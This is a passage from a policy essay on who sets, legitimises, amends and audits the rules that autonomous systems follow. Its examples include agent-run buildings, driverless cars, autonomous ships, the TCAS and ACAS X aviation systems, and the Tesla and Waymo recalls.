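None of the five systems lets an agent appeal against its removal. Ghoroghi's proposal for agents that run buildings includes appeals, and it makes some rules harder to change than others. Changing an ordinary rule, such as the normal temperature range, requires only the recorded consent of the parties it binds, while changing an entrenched rule requires notice, consent from every class of party, and a human's approval.

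Ghoroghi gives the example of an office building on a summer afternoon. The normal temperature range is 21 to 26°C, and the tenants' agent may raise the upper limit by one degree in return for payment. An entrenched rule sets an absolute maximum of 28°C.

1. At 13:20, the electricity grid's agent offers to pay the building to use 120 kilowatts less between 14:00 and 16:00.
2. The building operator's agent proposes to cut 150 kilowatts by reducing the cooling, because a larger cut earns more.
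3. The checking program predicts 27.5°C on the top floor, with a margin of error of one degree. The temperature could reach 28.5°C, so the program blocks the plan.
4. The operator's agent proposes a smaller cut of 120 kilowatts and some cooling in advance. The prediction falls to 26.9°C, or 27.9°C at worst, and the program accepts the plan 47 seconds after the grid's request.

If the operator thought the refusal was wrong, it could appeal to an independent audit body, where people would examine the program's record of past errors. The building's carbon limit works by enforcement instead of regimentation. The program's forecasts are too uncertain for it to block commands over carbon, so auditors compare meter readings with the limit afterwards and can eventually exclude an agent that keeps exceeding it.

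Ghoroghi presents this as a research agenda, and the afternoon is a hypothetical example. The design also depends on every command passing through one checkpoint before reaching the equipment. A marketplace could build a similar checkpoint for sales on its own site, but two agents that message each other directly would bypass it.

Someone still has to choose the building's 28°C temperature limit, which Ghoroghi calls a political choice. Lowering it would protect people who are vulnerable to heat but reduce what the building can earn from the grid. The tenants have the most at stake, yet they may not have chosen the agent that represents them.

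## What would make these rules legitimate?

A rule is legitimate if the people who live under it have good reason to treat it as binding, including those who wanted a different one. The tenants in Ghoroghi's office building, for example, have to live with a temperature limit that somebody else chose. They might have good reason to accept it if an elected council had set it, or if doctors had shown that it protects people who cope badly with heat.

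A rule can be legal or accepted without being legitimate. A carmaker can lawfully choose how closely its cars follow other vehicles without asking anyone. Passengers may accept a driverless taxi because it is cheap, while knowing nothing about the rules it follows, and the pedestrians it passes have not accepted the taxi or its rules.

### Where legitimacy can come from

Much of the usual vocabulary for legitimacy comes from political scientists who study the European Union. Fritz Scharpf's *Governing in Europe* (1999) distinguishes input legitimacy, which comes from following the wishes of the people governed, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) adds throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the rule-makers are competent, open and accountable, and whether they listen to people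 with an interest in the result. Input legitimacy can come from an elected body's authorisation or from the participation of those affected. Expertise is mainly a means to good output.

The argument for leaving the rules to an elected legislature is that people who will never agree on the right gap between cars can still agree on who should decide, and can vote the decision-makers out. But this argument weakens the further a decision is delegated. Britain's Parliament required vehicles to drive "safely and legally", a minister writes the safety principles, and a company then picks a gap of 6 or 8 seconds for turning across traffic. Voters have little influence over that gap. Accountability is weaker still at sea, because a flag State's government answers to its own voters, few of whom will ever encounter its ships.

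People affected by a rule often know things that its writers don't, and they bear the consequences if it is wrong. That is a good reason to ask seafarers when a ship should start to turn. But the people who take part are rarely typical of those affected. Few delegations wrote papers on the last draft of the MASS Code, and a shipping line can send someone to a meeting more easily than the crew of a fishing boat can.

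A fair and open procedure gives the losing side a hearing and reasons, and it catches mistakes. Public comment led IEX to remove an advantage it had given its own order-forwarding service. But a committee can follow its procedure perfectly and still adopt a bad number. Schmidt argues that good process can't make up for ignoring people or serving them badly, but that secrecy or corruption can discredit an otherwise sound rule.

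Experts have a strong claim to set thresholds that depend on physics, because a vote can't change a car's stopping distance. They can also estimate how often a 6-second gap will make an oncoming driver brake, but they have no special authority on how much braking other drivers should put up with. In a more serious example, an Uber car in autonomous mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. *The politics of autonomous vehicles* (Stilgoe and Mladenović, 2022) attributes her death to choices by Uber's managers and engineers about acceptable safety and about the balance between false alarms and missed hazards. Making a car less sensitive reduces braking for plastic bags but makes the car more likely to miss a person. Engineers can measure both error rates, but they can't determine from those measurements which balance is right.

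Good results may be the strongest reason to accept a rule as legitimate. If a rule prevents thousands of deaths, it seems perverse to reject it because of who wrote it. But nobody knows the results when the rule first goes into the software, and total deaths can fall while one group's deaths rise. Stilgoe and Mladenović point out that since 2000, US roads have become safer for drivers and more dangerous for pedestrians. Suppose a driving policy cut deaths in a city from 100 a year to 70, while pedestrian deaths rose from 20 to 25. Pedestrians could still fairly ask who had agreed to the policy.

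How much each of these reasons matters depends on the rule. Almost any competent authority can choose between keep-right and keep-left, as long as it tells everyone. But if a rule makes one group wait or run a risk for another's benefit, good overall results are not enough to make it legitimate, and the group that loses has a much stronger claim to be heard.

### Private standards bodies

Unelected organisations write much of the detail in technical rules. One is IEEE, which published the standard on the assumptions a car's safety model must include. ISO, the best-known international standards body, is made up of national standards organisations, one per country. Companies employ many of the experts on its committees.

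Helping to write a standard is expensive, even when membership is cheap. Suppose a standard takes three years to write, and following the process properly takes a fifth of one person's time. A carmaker would hardly notice, but a cycling charity with five employees would spend 4% of its staff time on a single document and would also have to pay for travel.

*The New Global Rulers* (2011), by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, draws on surveys of companies about international product and accounting standards. They found that standard-setting produces winners and losers, and that technical merit alone doesn't decide who wins. Companies did well if their national system gave them early notice of proposals and let them present a common position. This favoured Europeans in product standards, because their national standards bodies feed directly into ISO. The United States has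 hundreds of competing standards organisations, and American companies more often heard about a proposal after others had made the important choices. Americans had the advantage in accounting, where the United States had a single dominant standard-setter.

Many of the losers were companies with plenty of engineers. If they can miss the moment to object, a pedestrians' association almost certainly will.

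Legislatures have good reasons to delegate rule-writing. They employ few engineers, a statute can take years to amend, and industry pays for most of the work on a standard. An international standard also spares manufacturers from building a different product for each country. The US National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use private consensus standards where practical instead of writing their own. A legislature that delegates can still reject a standard, but only if someone working for it understands the standard well enough to find its flaws.

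The European Union tries to correct the imbalance by funding organisations that represent consumers, workers and environmental interests in standards work. These organisations can argue their case in European committees but have no vote, so the funding improves the procedure more than it shifts power.

### Should people have to pay to read a rule?

Standards bodies usually sell their documents, sometimes for more than $100 each. They argue that sales pay for their work. Without that income, the money would have to come from taxpayers or from higher fees for participants, which would shut out more of the groups that already struggle to take part. This argument is serious when a standard is only advice, but much weaker once the standard has legal force, because people need to be able to read a law in order to criticise it.

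The EU Court of Justice ruled on public access to technical standards in March 2024, in a case about toys. Under EU law, authorities presume that a product meets certain legal requirements if it follows a "harmonised" standard. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four such standards. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest required the Commission to disclose the four standards. The court didn't decide whether copyright protects harmonised standards, so the judgment helps people obtain them but doesn't clearly allow republication.

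American courts have approached the problem through copyright. A private standard becomes binding when an agency incorporates it into a regulation, as federal vehicle safety rules do with some test methods. In September 2023 the D.C. Circuit ruled that Public.Resource.Org could post incorporated standards online without permission because non-commercial posting was fair use, an exception to copyright. The court therefore did not have to decide whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law. In October 2024 a federal judge in Philadelphia applied similar reasoning to UpCodes, a company that publishes building codes commercially, and refused to order it to take down standards belonging to ASTM, a large American standards body, while the case continued. ASTM appealed.

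Free access to standards would help less with driverless cars than with toys, because IEEE 2846 lets each company set its own figures. A cyclist could read every standard and still not know how much room a particular car will leave.

### Flattening, hardening and standardising

Even a published rule may change when a developer turns it into code. *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (Tennant, Neels and colleagues, 2021) divides the rules of the road into layers of physical law, legal duty, official advice and social habit. Britain's Highway Code uses "must" for legal duties and "should" for advice. It tells drivers to flash their headlights only to show that they are there. Yet many drivers flash them to invite someone else to go first, and the other person usually understands.

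Tennant and colleagues expect software to merge these layers into one, because a program needs a definite instruction whether the original was a law, a piece of advice or a courtesy. They also expect it to make the rules that people now apply with discretion more rigid, and to standardise driving across places with different habits.

Programming a car to follow advice written for human drivers can turn that advice into a strict rule. Since 2022 the Highway Code has advised drivers overtaking a cyclist to leave at least 1.5 metres at speeds up to 30 mph, and more at higher speeds. On a road 4.5 metres wide, with a cyclist taking up the first 1.3 metres from the kerb, a car 1.9 metres wide can leave at most 1.3 metres. A human driver might creep past, but a car programmed with a fixed minimum of 1.5 metres would stay behind the cyclist until the road widened, holding up the traffic behind it.

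Tennant and colleagues worry that governments will rearrange streets to suit the software, as they once did for cars. The architect of the first Highway Code was also vice-chairman of the Royal Automobile Club, and argued for greater control over how pedestrians crossed the road. Some promoters of self-driving cars now suggest that pedestrians carry radio tags to help cars detect them. One engineer at a self-driving company told the researchers that the law should change to follow the company's new rules if those rules were good.

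But the discretion that software would remove often works in drivers' favour. For *How should automated vehicles (AVs) interpret the rules of the road?*, Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst (2021) held eight focus groups with 65 people in the Bristol area. Several cyclists said drivers seldom gave them the recommended room, and some expected to feel safer among cars programmed to follow the Highway Code. Tennant and colleagues themselves accept that coded rules could correct some injustices and make a minimum passing distance enforceable for the first time.

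An exact number in software is also easier to dispute than a habit among drivers. Rolling through stop signs is so common in parts of the United States that it has a nickname, the "California roll", and regulators can't use a recall to stop drivers from doing it. Once Tesla wrote the practice into its software with an exact top speed, regulators could have it removed.

This defence works only if people outside the company can find out the number. Regulators could get Tesla's number, but a pedestrian at the junction could not. A secret fixed rule may well be worse than a vague one, because it removes the driver's discretion and gives other people nothing specific to challenge. Publishing the number would not make one standard suitable everywhere, since a minimum that suits a wide suburban road could block traffic in a medieval town centre. The argument of Tennant and colleagues is therefore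 strongest against rules that a company writes privately and applies everywhere, and weakest against published minimums that protect people outside the car.

### Public dialogues in Britain

Tennant and colleagues want a democratic debate about such trade-offs, and Britain has tried several debates of this kind. *Future roads public dialogue* (Kantar Public, 2018) reports on 99 people who attended three workshops about new road technologies. *CAV public acceptability dialogue* (McCool, 2019) describes a larger dialogue that followed between October and December 2018, with 15 workshops in five places and 158 people completing at least two of their three sessions. They questioned specialists, and some of them tried a simulator, a self-driving pod or a highly automated car.

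Most participants were fairly positive about the technology but attached conditions. They felt strongly that regulators should control manufacturers closely and hold them accountable for accidents. Some feared that companies would put profit before safety, and some doubted that the government was able or willing to regulate. Many thought automation would arrive whatever the public said, but believed they should have some influence over how it happened.

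The organisers had planned to ask about the government's role in developing and deploying the technology. After talking to policy stakeholders, they gave this question lower priority to make time for one about sharing vehicles. Whoever sets the agenda of a dialogue can leave out the question of who writes the rules, though in this case participants raised accountability anyway.

Stilgoe and Cohen (2021), in *Rejecting acceptance*, analyse two large dialogues they were involved in. They criticise a common model in which people learn about a technology, accept it and then adopt it. This model treats the public as users instead of citizens. A user can say what would make a driverless bus comfortable, but a citizen can also ask whether the street needs one and who should set its rules.

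Later events varied in how much participants had to do. In Greater Manchester, 57 participants spent a day in October 2019 discussing driverless vehicles and had to reach conclusions together at their tables, according to Involve's *Citizens' Conversation on Driverless Vehicles Report*. The *Great self-driving exploration*, which the Department for Transport commissioned in 2022, was partly about what "end users" need. It took vehicles to three areas for a week each, used a fourth area for comparison, and involved more than 1,000 people, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

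The Bristol focus groups came closest to discussing the rules themselves. Ricci and colleagues observe that developers like to talk about rare emergencies and exceptions. Participants instead asked how a car would overtake a cyclist, tell whether a pedestrian meant to cross, or edge out of a busy junction. One asked whether legislation would set how a car treats other road users or leave each manufacturer to decide. The groups were better educated than the general population and skewed towards middle-aged white people, so other groups might have asked different questions.

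### Ethical goal functions

*Self-driving but guided by people* (Reed, Houghton and colleagues, 2023) tried to turn public opinion into something a machine could use. In 2021, Reed and several other researchers had proposed that self-driving vehicles should have an ethical goal function, which is a mathematical description of the values that a society wants a system to follow. They wanted this function to have "democratic legitimacy". The communities affected would contribute to it, and a government agency would oversee the process, so that people who disliked the result could say so when they voted. The function could differ between places and change over time, and manufacturers could still offer sportier or more comfortable driving within its limits.

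The proposal didn't explain how a community would write such a function. To find out, Reed and colleagues analysed 1,502 responses to an online survey, which had recruited mainly through Facebook, and held two workshops with 15 people in total. Everyone considered a small self-driving bus in a city. Survey respondents rated their agreement with statements from 0 to 10:

| Statement about the bus | Mean agreement |
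|---|---|
| It must share its data with investigators after a crash | 8.94 |
| It should not break road rules to avoid holding up traffic | 7.68 |
| It should break road rules to avoid a collision | 7.32 |
| It should take emergency action to avoid a pedestrian, even at some risk to passengers | 6.96 |
| In an unavoidable collision with another vehicle, it should put its passengers first | 5.23 |
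| It may take more risks to make up lost time | 3.39 |

The second and third answers both use the example of crossing double white lines, and together they form a priority order. Avoiding a collision comes before obeying the lines, which comes before saving time.

Even so, Reed and colleagues found that legality was one of the least important values in the survey but one of the most important in the workshops. The difference in method probably explains much of this. The survey's legality score went down when people agreed that the bus should swerve across the lines to save a pedestrian. In the workshops, people ranked legality, defined as obeying the rules "at all times", against other values. Someone who wanted the bus to obey the law except in emergencies could therefore score low on legality in the survey but rank it highly in the workshop. Some of the disagreement seems real, though.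 Survey respondents tended to favour breaking a rule to let an ambulance through, while most of the workshop participants who discussed this did not.

People agreed enough to support a few "red lines", such as improving road safety, protecting all road users equally and not taking risks to save time or money. Reed and colleagues concluded that people's views on many other topics were too diverse for agreement on a mathematical description. Averaging the answers wouldn't solve this, because if half a town wants the bus to put passengers first and the other half wants the opposite, a rule halfway between the two may suit nobody.

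The red lines also need numbers before a bus can follow them. Any bus that pulls out of a junction takes some risk to save time, and a bus that took no risk would never move. One workshop participant wanted a legal framework "set by society and not by the manufacturers", but somebody would still have to decide how large a gap in traffic the framework requires before a bus can pull out.

### Can the public judge thresholds?

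Reed and colleagues suggest using simulations to find numbers for these rules, such as how large a gap a bus needs to pull out into traffic. People would watch a simulated bus pull out and say whether it looked safe. If one person approved, the next would see a smaller gap, and the researchers would keep adjusting it until they found the best answer for that community.

This might produce a figure of, say, 6 seconds, but it would measure how safe a gap looks, which may differ from how safe it is. The figure would also depend on the viewpoint, because someone watching from a seat on the bus may be happy with a gap that would alarm an oncoming motorcyclist.

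It would be better to show people the consequences of each rule. Suppose engineers found that a bus that needs an 8-second gap in traffic before turning waits 40 seconds on average at a certain junction and makes another driver brake hard once in 10,000 turns. With a 6-second gap, it waits 15 seconds but causes hard braking five times as often. People who couldn't calculate these figures could still sensibly prefer one rule to the other. They may disagree, particularly bus passengers and motorcyclists, but a regulator would then know whose preference it was overruling.

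Ordinary people can also improve the form of a rule. One man in a Bristol focus group suggested that a car could pass closer to a cyclist if it slowed down. The Highway Code's 2022 advice also ties passing distance to speed. Another participant said that police officers had criticised cyclists for riding in the middle of the road, although it was the safest place to be. This person asked how anyone could guarantee that the cars' programmers would know that.

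Most choices don't need a public dialogue. People have little to add on how well tyres grip a wet road, and they don't need to deliberate about which side ships should pass on. The best candidates for one are thresholds that move risk or delay from one group to another, such as how much room a car leaves a cyclist or how long it waits for someone who crosses slowly, especially if those who lose aren't the manufacturer's customers. A legislature should decide whether a machine may favour some people's lives over others', as in Germany. An unelected panel of 158 people can inform that decision but shouldn't make it.

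The British government recently asked the public about the broader standard behind these thresholds. On 17 June 2026 it published a draft of the minister's safety principles, and *Automated vehicles* (2026) invited comments from anyone, with no technical expertise needed. *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), published the same day, reports research in which members of the public discussed what "careful and competent" driving means. The answers could matter because the minister will use the principles to decide which vehicles to authorise and may consider them when imposing sanctions, according to *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. But the draft describes behaviours expected of a careful and competent driver. Unless the final version gives a distance for passing cyclists, manufacturers will still choose that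 distance, even if people write in to ask for more room.

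## How are the rules changed once machines run on them?

Suppose Britain's transport minister set a minimum distance for passing cyclists, and crash records later showed that it was too small. To raise it, the minister would have to consult again and give Parliament a chance to object. Within days, a carmaker could increase the distance programmed into every car it has sold. Treaties usually take years to change, regulations take months or years, and software can change overnight, so the rule a machine follows may change several times before anyone amends the law behind it.

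### Treaties that change unless governments object

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) is the main treaty on how ships are built and equipped. Amendments once needed the active consent of two-thirds of the parties, and several sets of changes to the 1960 version never took effect because too few governments replied. Under the present version's tacit acceptance procedure, an amendment takes effect on a fixed date unless enough governments object.

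On 21 May 2026, for example, the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted SOLAS amendments on radio equipment and safety broadcasts. Under the IMO resolution, governments have until 1 July 2027 to object. The amendments take effect on 1 January 2028 unless more than a third of the parties object, or the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of that tonnage, so with one or two other large registries they could block an amendment that every other country wanted.

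The committee had approved the drafts in mid-2025, and nobody submitted comments on the part about safety broadcasts. Even an uncontroversial change therefore takes about two and a half years from approval to effect. Some of this time is useful, because governments have to change laws and shipowners have to buy equipment.

COLREG has a longer procedure of its own, in Article VI of the *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs)* (1972):

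1. A government proposes an amendment, and two-thirds of those voting in the Maritime Safety Committee have to support it.
2. The IMO sends it to all parties at least six months before the Assembly, the IMO's full membership, considers it. The Assembly normally meets every two years.
3. Two-thirds of those voting in the Assembly have to support it. The Assembly also sets a deadline for objections and a date for the amendment to take effect.
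4. The amendment takes effect on that date unless more than a third of the parties have objected. There is no tonnage test.

Governments amended COLREG seven times between 1981 and 2013, according to a British government list, *Original COLREG and amendments* (2023). Each set of amendments took effect 18 to 25 months after the Assembly adopted it. If the committee approved a change for autonomous ships in spring 2027, the Assembly could adopt it late that year, and it would take effect in mid-2029 at the fastest previous pace.

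Most of the seven sets of amendments dealt with matters such as lights, sound signals, traffic lanes and distress signals. None changed the rules on head-on meetings and crossings, or the duties of give-way and stand-on vessels, so collision-avoidance software still has to follow the 1972 text of those rules. Courts can change the interpretation much faster. The UK Supreme Court's 2021 ruling on the crossing rule came with no amendment, notice period or deadline for builders to update their software.

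### The MASS Code's trial period

The MASS Code is voluntary, so the Maritime Safety Committee can revise it by passing another resolution. The mandatory version will need a new chapter of SOLAS and will go through tacit acceptance. An "experience-building phase" comes first, in which governments and companies report how the voluntary Code works in practice. The road map calls for several summaries of the data and then a comprehensive report, while work on the mandatory text continues.

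MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* reports that governments are to develop the mandatory code in 2028 and adopt it by 1 July 2030, and that it is to take effect on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption. The road map includes a later check on whether the text is mature enough.

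In May 2026 the working group ran out of time to discuss how the phase should work. The committee left this to its next session, scheduled for 14 to 18 December according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). As of early December, nobody had decided what data to collect. South Korea had proposed three stages modelled on the IMO's approach to its treaty on ballast water, and Japan had proposed a standard feedback form. Other delegations wanted to keep the reporting light, or asked the committee to allow for developing countries' limited capacity. One view was that the quality of the rules should take priority over the 2030 target.

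The committee should ask for the software version, whatever form it chooses. If a builder updates its collision-avoidance program every three months, a ship that entered service in July 2026 will have received 22 updates by January 2032. A near miss in 2027 might be due to a threshold that the builder deleted in 2028. Without version numbers, governments could write a mandatory rule to fix a problem that no longer exists, or overlook a problem that a later update introduced.

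The voluntary Code also leaves some doubt about which updates a flag State has to approve. Its guidance lists documents, including the risk assessment, that should be revised during operation "in case of changes in the approved concept, assumptions and conditions". A builder that moves the start of a give-way manoeuvre from four miles to three has probably changed an assumption, but one that retrains the program that recognises fishing boats may think it hasn't, even though the ship could now start some of its turns later.

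### How a recall rewrites a rule

Manufacturers can fix a defect in a car's driving software by sending out a new version wirelessly, whereas a recall used to mean that owners took their cars to a garage for a new part. Every car that installs the new version starts to follow a different rule.

Tesla's rolling stops show how quickly a rule can be changed. Tesla introduced the feature in October 2020 for drivers testing its most advanced driver-assistance software. NHTSA officials met the company twice in January 2022 to discuss it. On 20 January, the day after the second meeting, Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 cars, and it planned to disable the feature with an update in early February. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries linked to the feature.

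For about 15 months, Tesla's engineers in effect replaced the states' full-stop rule for some customers, and no official had to approve the change first. NHTSA then used its power over vehicle defects to get the states' rule back into the cars.

### Waymo's freeway bar and recalls

In November 2026, a state regulator and Waymo changed the rules for Waymo's driverless taxis within days of each other. The taxis had been entering freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo counted eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 10 November, one of the taxis briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

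California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in the rest of the country too, its second such pause of the year (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The company said that none of the incidents had caused a collision or an injury.

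On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned the closed lanes, and Waymo's cars had to stay off freeways while the company worked on a permanent remedy.

The other recall concerned intersections where a police officer directs traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer who was then temporarily blocked from view. Waymo's engineers had to decide how long an officer's signal stays in force once the car can't see the officer, which few traffic codes address. They finished the update on 6 November, 13 days before the company filed the recall.

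So California's regulator wrote the freeway ban for its own state, and Waymo wrote the wider pause and the new rule on hand signals. US manufacturers can send out a remedy without NHTSA's prior approval. The agency can investigate afterwards if a remedy seems not to work, and in November it was investigating an earlier Waymo update. Waymo had changed its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, but Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

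Countries that use type approval can be stricter. Under UN Regulation No. 156, a manufacturer must assess whether each update affects anything the authority approved and, if so, get a further approval before releasing it. This review lets officials catch bad rules, though it can also delay useful changes. It happens only if the manufacturer recognises that the update affects something the authority approved.

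### How two aircraft agree on opposite manoeuvres

Aviation has more experience than the car or shipping industries with changing a rule that two machines must follow together. Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS II, which the United States began to require around 1990. It advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Two vehicles meeting head-on face a similar choice. The aircraft are safe if one climbs and the other descends, but they may collide if both do the same.

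TCAS II solves this with messages and a tie-breaker:

1. About once a second, each aircraft's system requests the other's altitude by radio and works out the distance from how long the reply takes.
2. If the aircraft could come dangerously close within roughly 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude, a system selects "climb" or "descend", usually whichever would leave more vertical space.
3. It sends its choice to the other aircraft, whose system must select the opposite.
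4. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher identification number reverses its choice.

Each aircraft gets its identification number when an authority registers it. The number makes a good tie-breaker because it has nothing to do with safety, so nobody has a reason to argue about it.

Pilots still have to follow the advice from TCAS II. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss air traffic controller, working two stations alone, noticed the conflict late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS II advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The controller couldn't see this advice and repeated the instruction to descend. The Boeing's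 crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

The two machines had agreed correctly, but there was no order of priority between the machine and the controller. Guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, left room for the pilot's judgement. The Tupolev's operating manual described the controller's instructions as the more important protection, while many Western airlines trained pilots to follow TCAS. German investigators found the various rules incomplete and partly contradictory. There had been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS. About 100 people were injured in the violent manoeuvres.

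### Changing the rule and the software

The crash led authorities to change both the rule for pilots and the software:

| Change | Date | Time after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO tells pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller instructs otherwise | November 2003 | Nearly 17 months |
| Engineers finish the standard for an improved version, 7.1 | June 2008 | 6 years |
| European Union requires version 7.1 on new aircraft | March 2012 | Nearly 10 years |
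| European Union requires it on aircraft already in service | December 2015 | More than 13 years |

The software could reverse its advice if one aircraft was not complying, but this reversal worked poorly when both aircraft moved in the same direction at almost the same height. European researchers had found this weakness before the Überlingen accident. Version 7.1 corrects it, and would probably have advised the Boeing's crew to climb when the Tupolev kept descending.

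Version 7.1 also replaced the spoken instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off", because some pilots had responded to the old wording by climbing or descending faster when they should have reduced their vertical speed. Pilots as well as computers have to interpret a rule of this kind, so an ambiguous phrase can be as dangerous as a bad threshold.

The engineers needed time to test the correction because a reversal that prevents one collision could cause another in a slightly different encounter. But another seven and a half years passed between the standard and the EU's final deadline, mostly so that the finished program could be installed on aircraft, so these dates don't show that software is harder to change than a rule for people. US rules let airlines keep older versions in service.

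### Who set the costs in ACAS X?

The successor to TCAS II, called ACAS X, makes it easier to see where human judgement enters. TCAS II relies on a large set of hand-written conditions. For ACAS X, engineers assign costs to outcomes such as a near-collision, an unnecessary alert or a reversal of earlier advice, and a computer works out which advice has the lowest expected cost. In simplified form, the calculation is:

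`J(s) = min over a of [ c(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) · J(s′) ]`

Here s is the situation, including the aircraft's relative height, their vertical speeds and the time until they meet. The advice a can be no advice at all, and c is its immediate cost. The probability that the situation will be s′ a second later is p, and J is the lowest expected total cost from a given situation. The computer starts from when the aircraft meet and works backwards, one second at a time. It stores the results in a table that the aircraft uses during flight.

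The penalties determine when the system issues an alert. If a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an alert carries a penalty of 1, then, leaving later decisions aside, an alert is worthwhile when it cuts the probability of a collision by more than 1 in 10,000. If the engineers raise the alert penalty to 5, the system stays silent unless an alert would cut the probability by more than 1 in 2,000. Pilots then get fewer false alarms, so they are more likely to trust the alerts they do get, but some warnings come later or not at all.

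Engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US government-funded research centre, chose the costs while developing the system for the Federal Aviation Administration. They ran the system through a very large number of simulated encounters, showed the results to pilots, manufacturers and aviation authorities, and adjusted the costs until the collision risk and the number of alerts both seemed acceptable. They did not derive the costs from the value of a human life. The standards organisations RTCA (American) and EUROCAE (European) published the standard for the large-airliner version in 2018, about ten years after the work began.

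Passengers were not represented separately in this process, but pilots were, and both groups had much the same interest in avoiding a collision. Because the standard includes the table, a manufacturer can't appeal to airlines that find alerts annoying by selling a system that alerts later than its competitors' systems, whereas a maker of driverless cars can make the equivalent choice alone.

### Fast private updates and slow public ones

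A fast update can save lives. If Waymo had needed 13 years to correct its response to hand signals, its cars would have encountered many police officers before the correction. Critics of slow procedures can also point out that delay keeps the rule already in the software in place, even if a company wrote it without asking anyone.

But updates spread mistakes just as fast. In October 2021 Tesla released an update to its test drivers that made some cars give false collision warnings or brake for no reason. Tesla disabled the affected functions within hours, sent out a correction within days, and then recalled more than 11,000 cars. Fast updates also limited the damage, but an error that shows up only in rare situations could stay in a fleet much longer.

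The history of TCAS suggests separating the time spent deciding on a rule change from the time spent installing it. Updates by radio can nearly eliminate the installation time with little loss of safety, but they don't reduce the need to test a new rule or consult the people it affects. Even if a company could install a new passing distance tonight, it would have no good reason to choose one that quickly unless the old distance was causing an emergency.

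Authorities could therefore let companies tighten rules immediately, subject to later review, but require approval before they relax them. A company could make its cars more cautious at once, but would need approval to let them follow cyclists more closely or roll through a stop sign. Under this system, Waymo could have left the freeways immediately in November 2026 but would have needed an official's consent to return. The SEC can already suspend exchange rules that took effect when they were filed.

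Caution in one place can create risk in another. A taxi that stays off the freeway may make the same trip on city streets, among pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's cars have a good record there. Sataua reports the company's own finding that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. But neither California's ban nor Waymo's pause removed all the risk from those trips, and people on the streets had no say in either decision.

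### When old and new versions meet

During any update, some machines run the new rule while others still run the old one. This is often harmless. A Waymo car that responds better to police officers is safer whether or not the car behind it has installed the update. Mixed versions are dangerous when one machine's manoeuvre is safe only if the other does its part.

The 2021 ruling on the crossing rule could have caused such a problem between two autonomous ships in the positions of Ever Smart and Alexandra 1. If the builder of the ship leaving the channel had updated its software to follow the ruling, that ship would hold its course, because the ruling requires the waiting ship to keep clear. But the waiting ship might still run a version based on the Court of Appeal's earlier judgment that the crossing rule didn't apply, so it wouldn't keep clear. The ships could then collide even though each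 followed an interpretation that was correct at some time.

TCAS avoids the worst of this because its designers kept the messages compatible. Aircraft with versions 7.0 and 7.1 can still agree on opposite directions, and ACAS X can coordinate with both, though an aircraft with the new version may lose some of the benefit if the other has the old one. Designers of ships and cars could likewise freely update what a machine decides alone and leave shared signals and duties unchanged for as long as possible. Regulators can help by adding to a priority order instead of reversing it.

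Some rules can't change gradually. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right, at 5 a.m. on 3 September 1967, vehicles on the road had to stop, cross over and wait before continuing. Parliament had approved the change four years earlier, although about 83% of voters had rejected the idea in a 1955 referendum. Connected machines could make such a switch more easily, because they can store the new rule in advance and all start using it at the same second.

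At sea, updating every ship's software on the same date might not put them all under the same rules. An amendment to COLREG replaces the old text only for governments that have not objected, and up to a third of the treaty's governments can object without stopping it from taking effect. Two ships with up-to-date software could therefore meet while each follows a different version of the treaty, the one that binds its flag State.

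## How can outsiders check the rules and the machines' compliance?

Software can change every few months, so someone outside the company needs to be able to find out which rule a machine is running and whether the rule is any good. Suppose a carmaker programs its cars to leave cyclists 1.5 metres, as Britain's Highway Code advises, but its engineers measure from the centre of the bicycle. The handlebars stick out about 30 centimetres, so a car that follows its program exactly leaves the cyclist about 1.2 metres. A tester who compares the cars with the company's specification will find nothing wrong.

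Even a correctly measured 1.5 metres could work badly. Cars that wait behind cyclists on narrow roads might provoke the drivers behind them into overtaking both. Checking a machine's rules therefore takes three different audits:

| Audit | Question | Evidence needed | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Does the coded rule match the law? | The rule, its thresholds and priority order, and the reasons for them | The maker, and an authority that asks |
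| Conformance | Does the machine follow the coded rule? | Test results, logs, and the software or a working copy | The maker, the authority and testers they admit |
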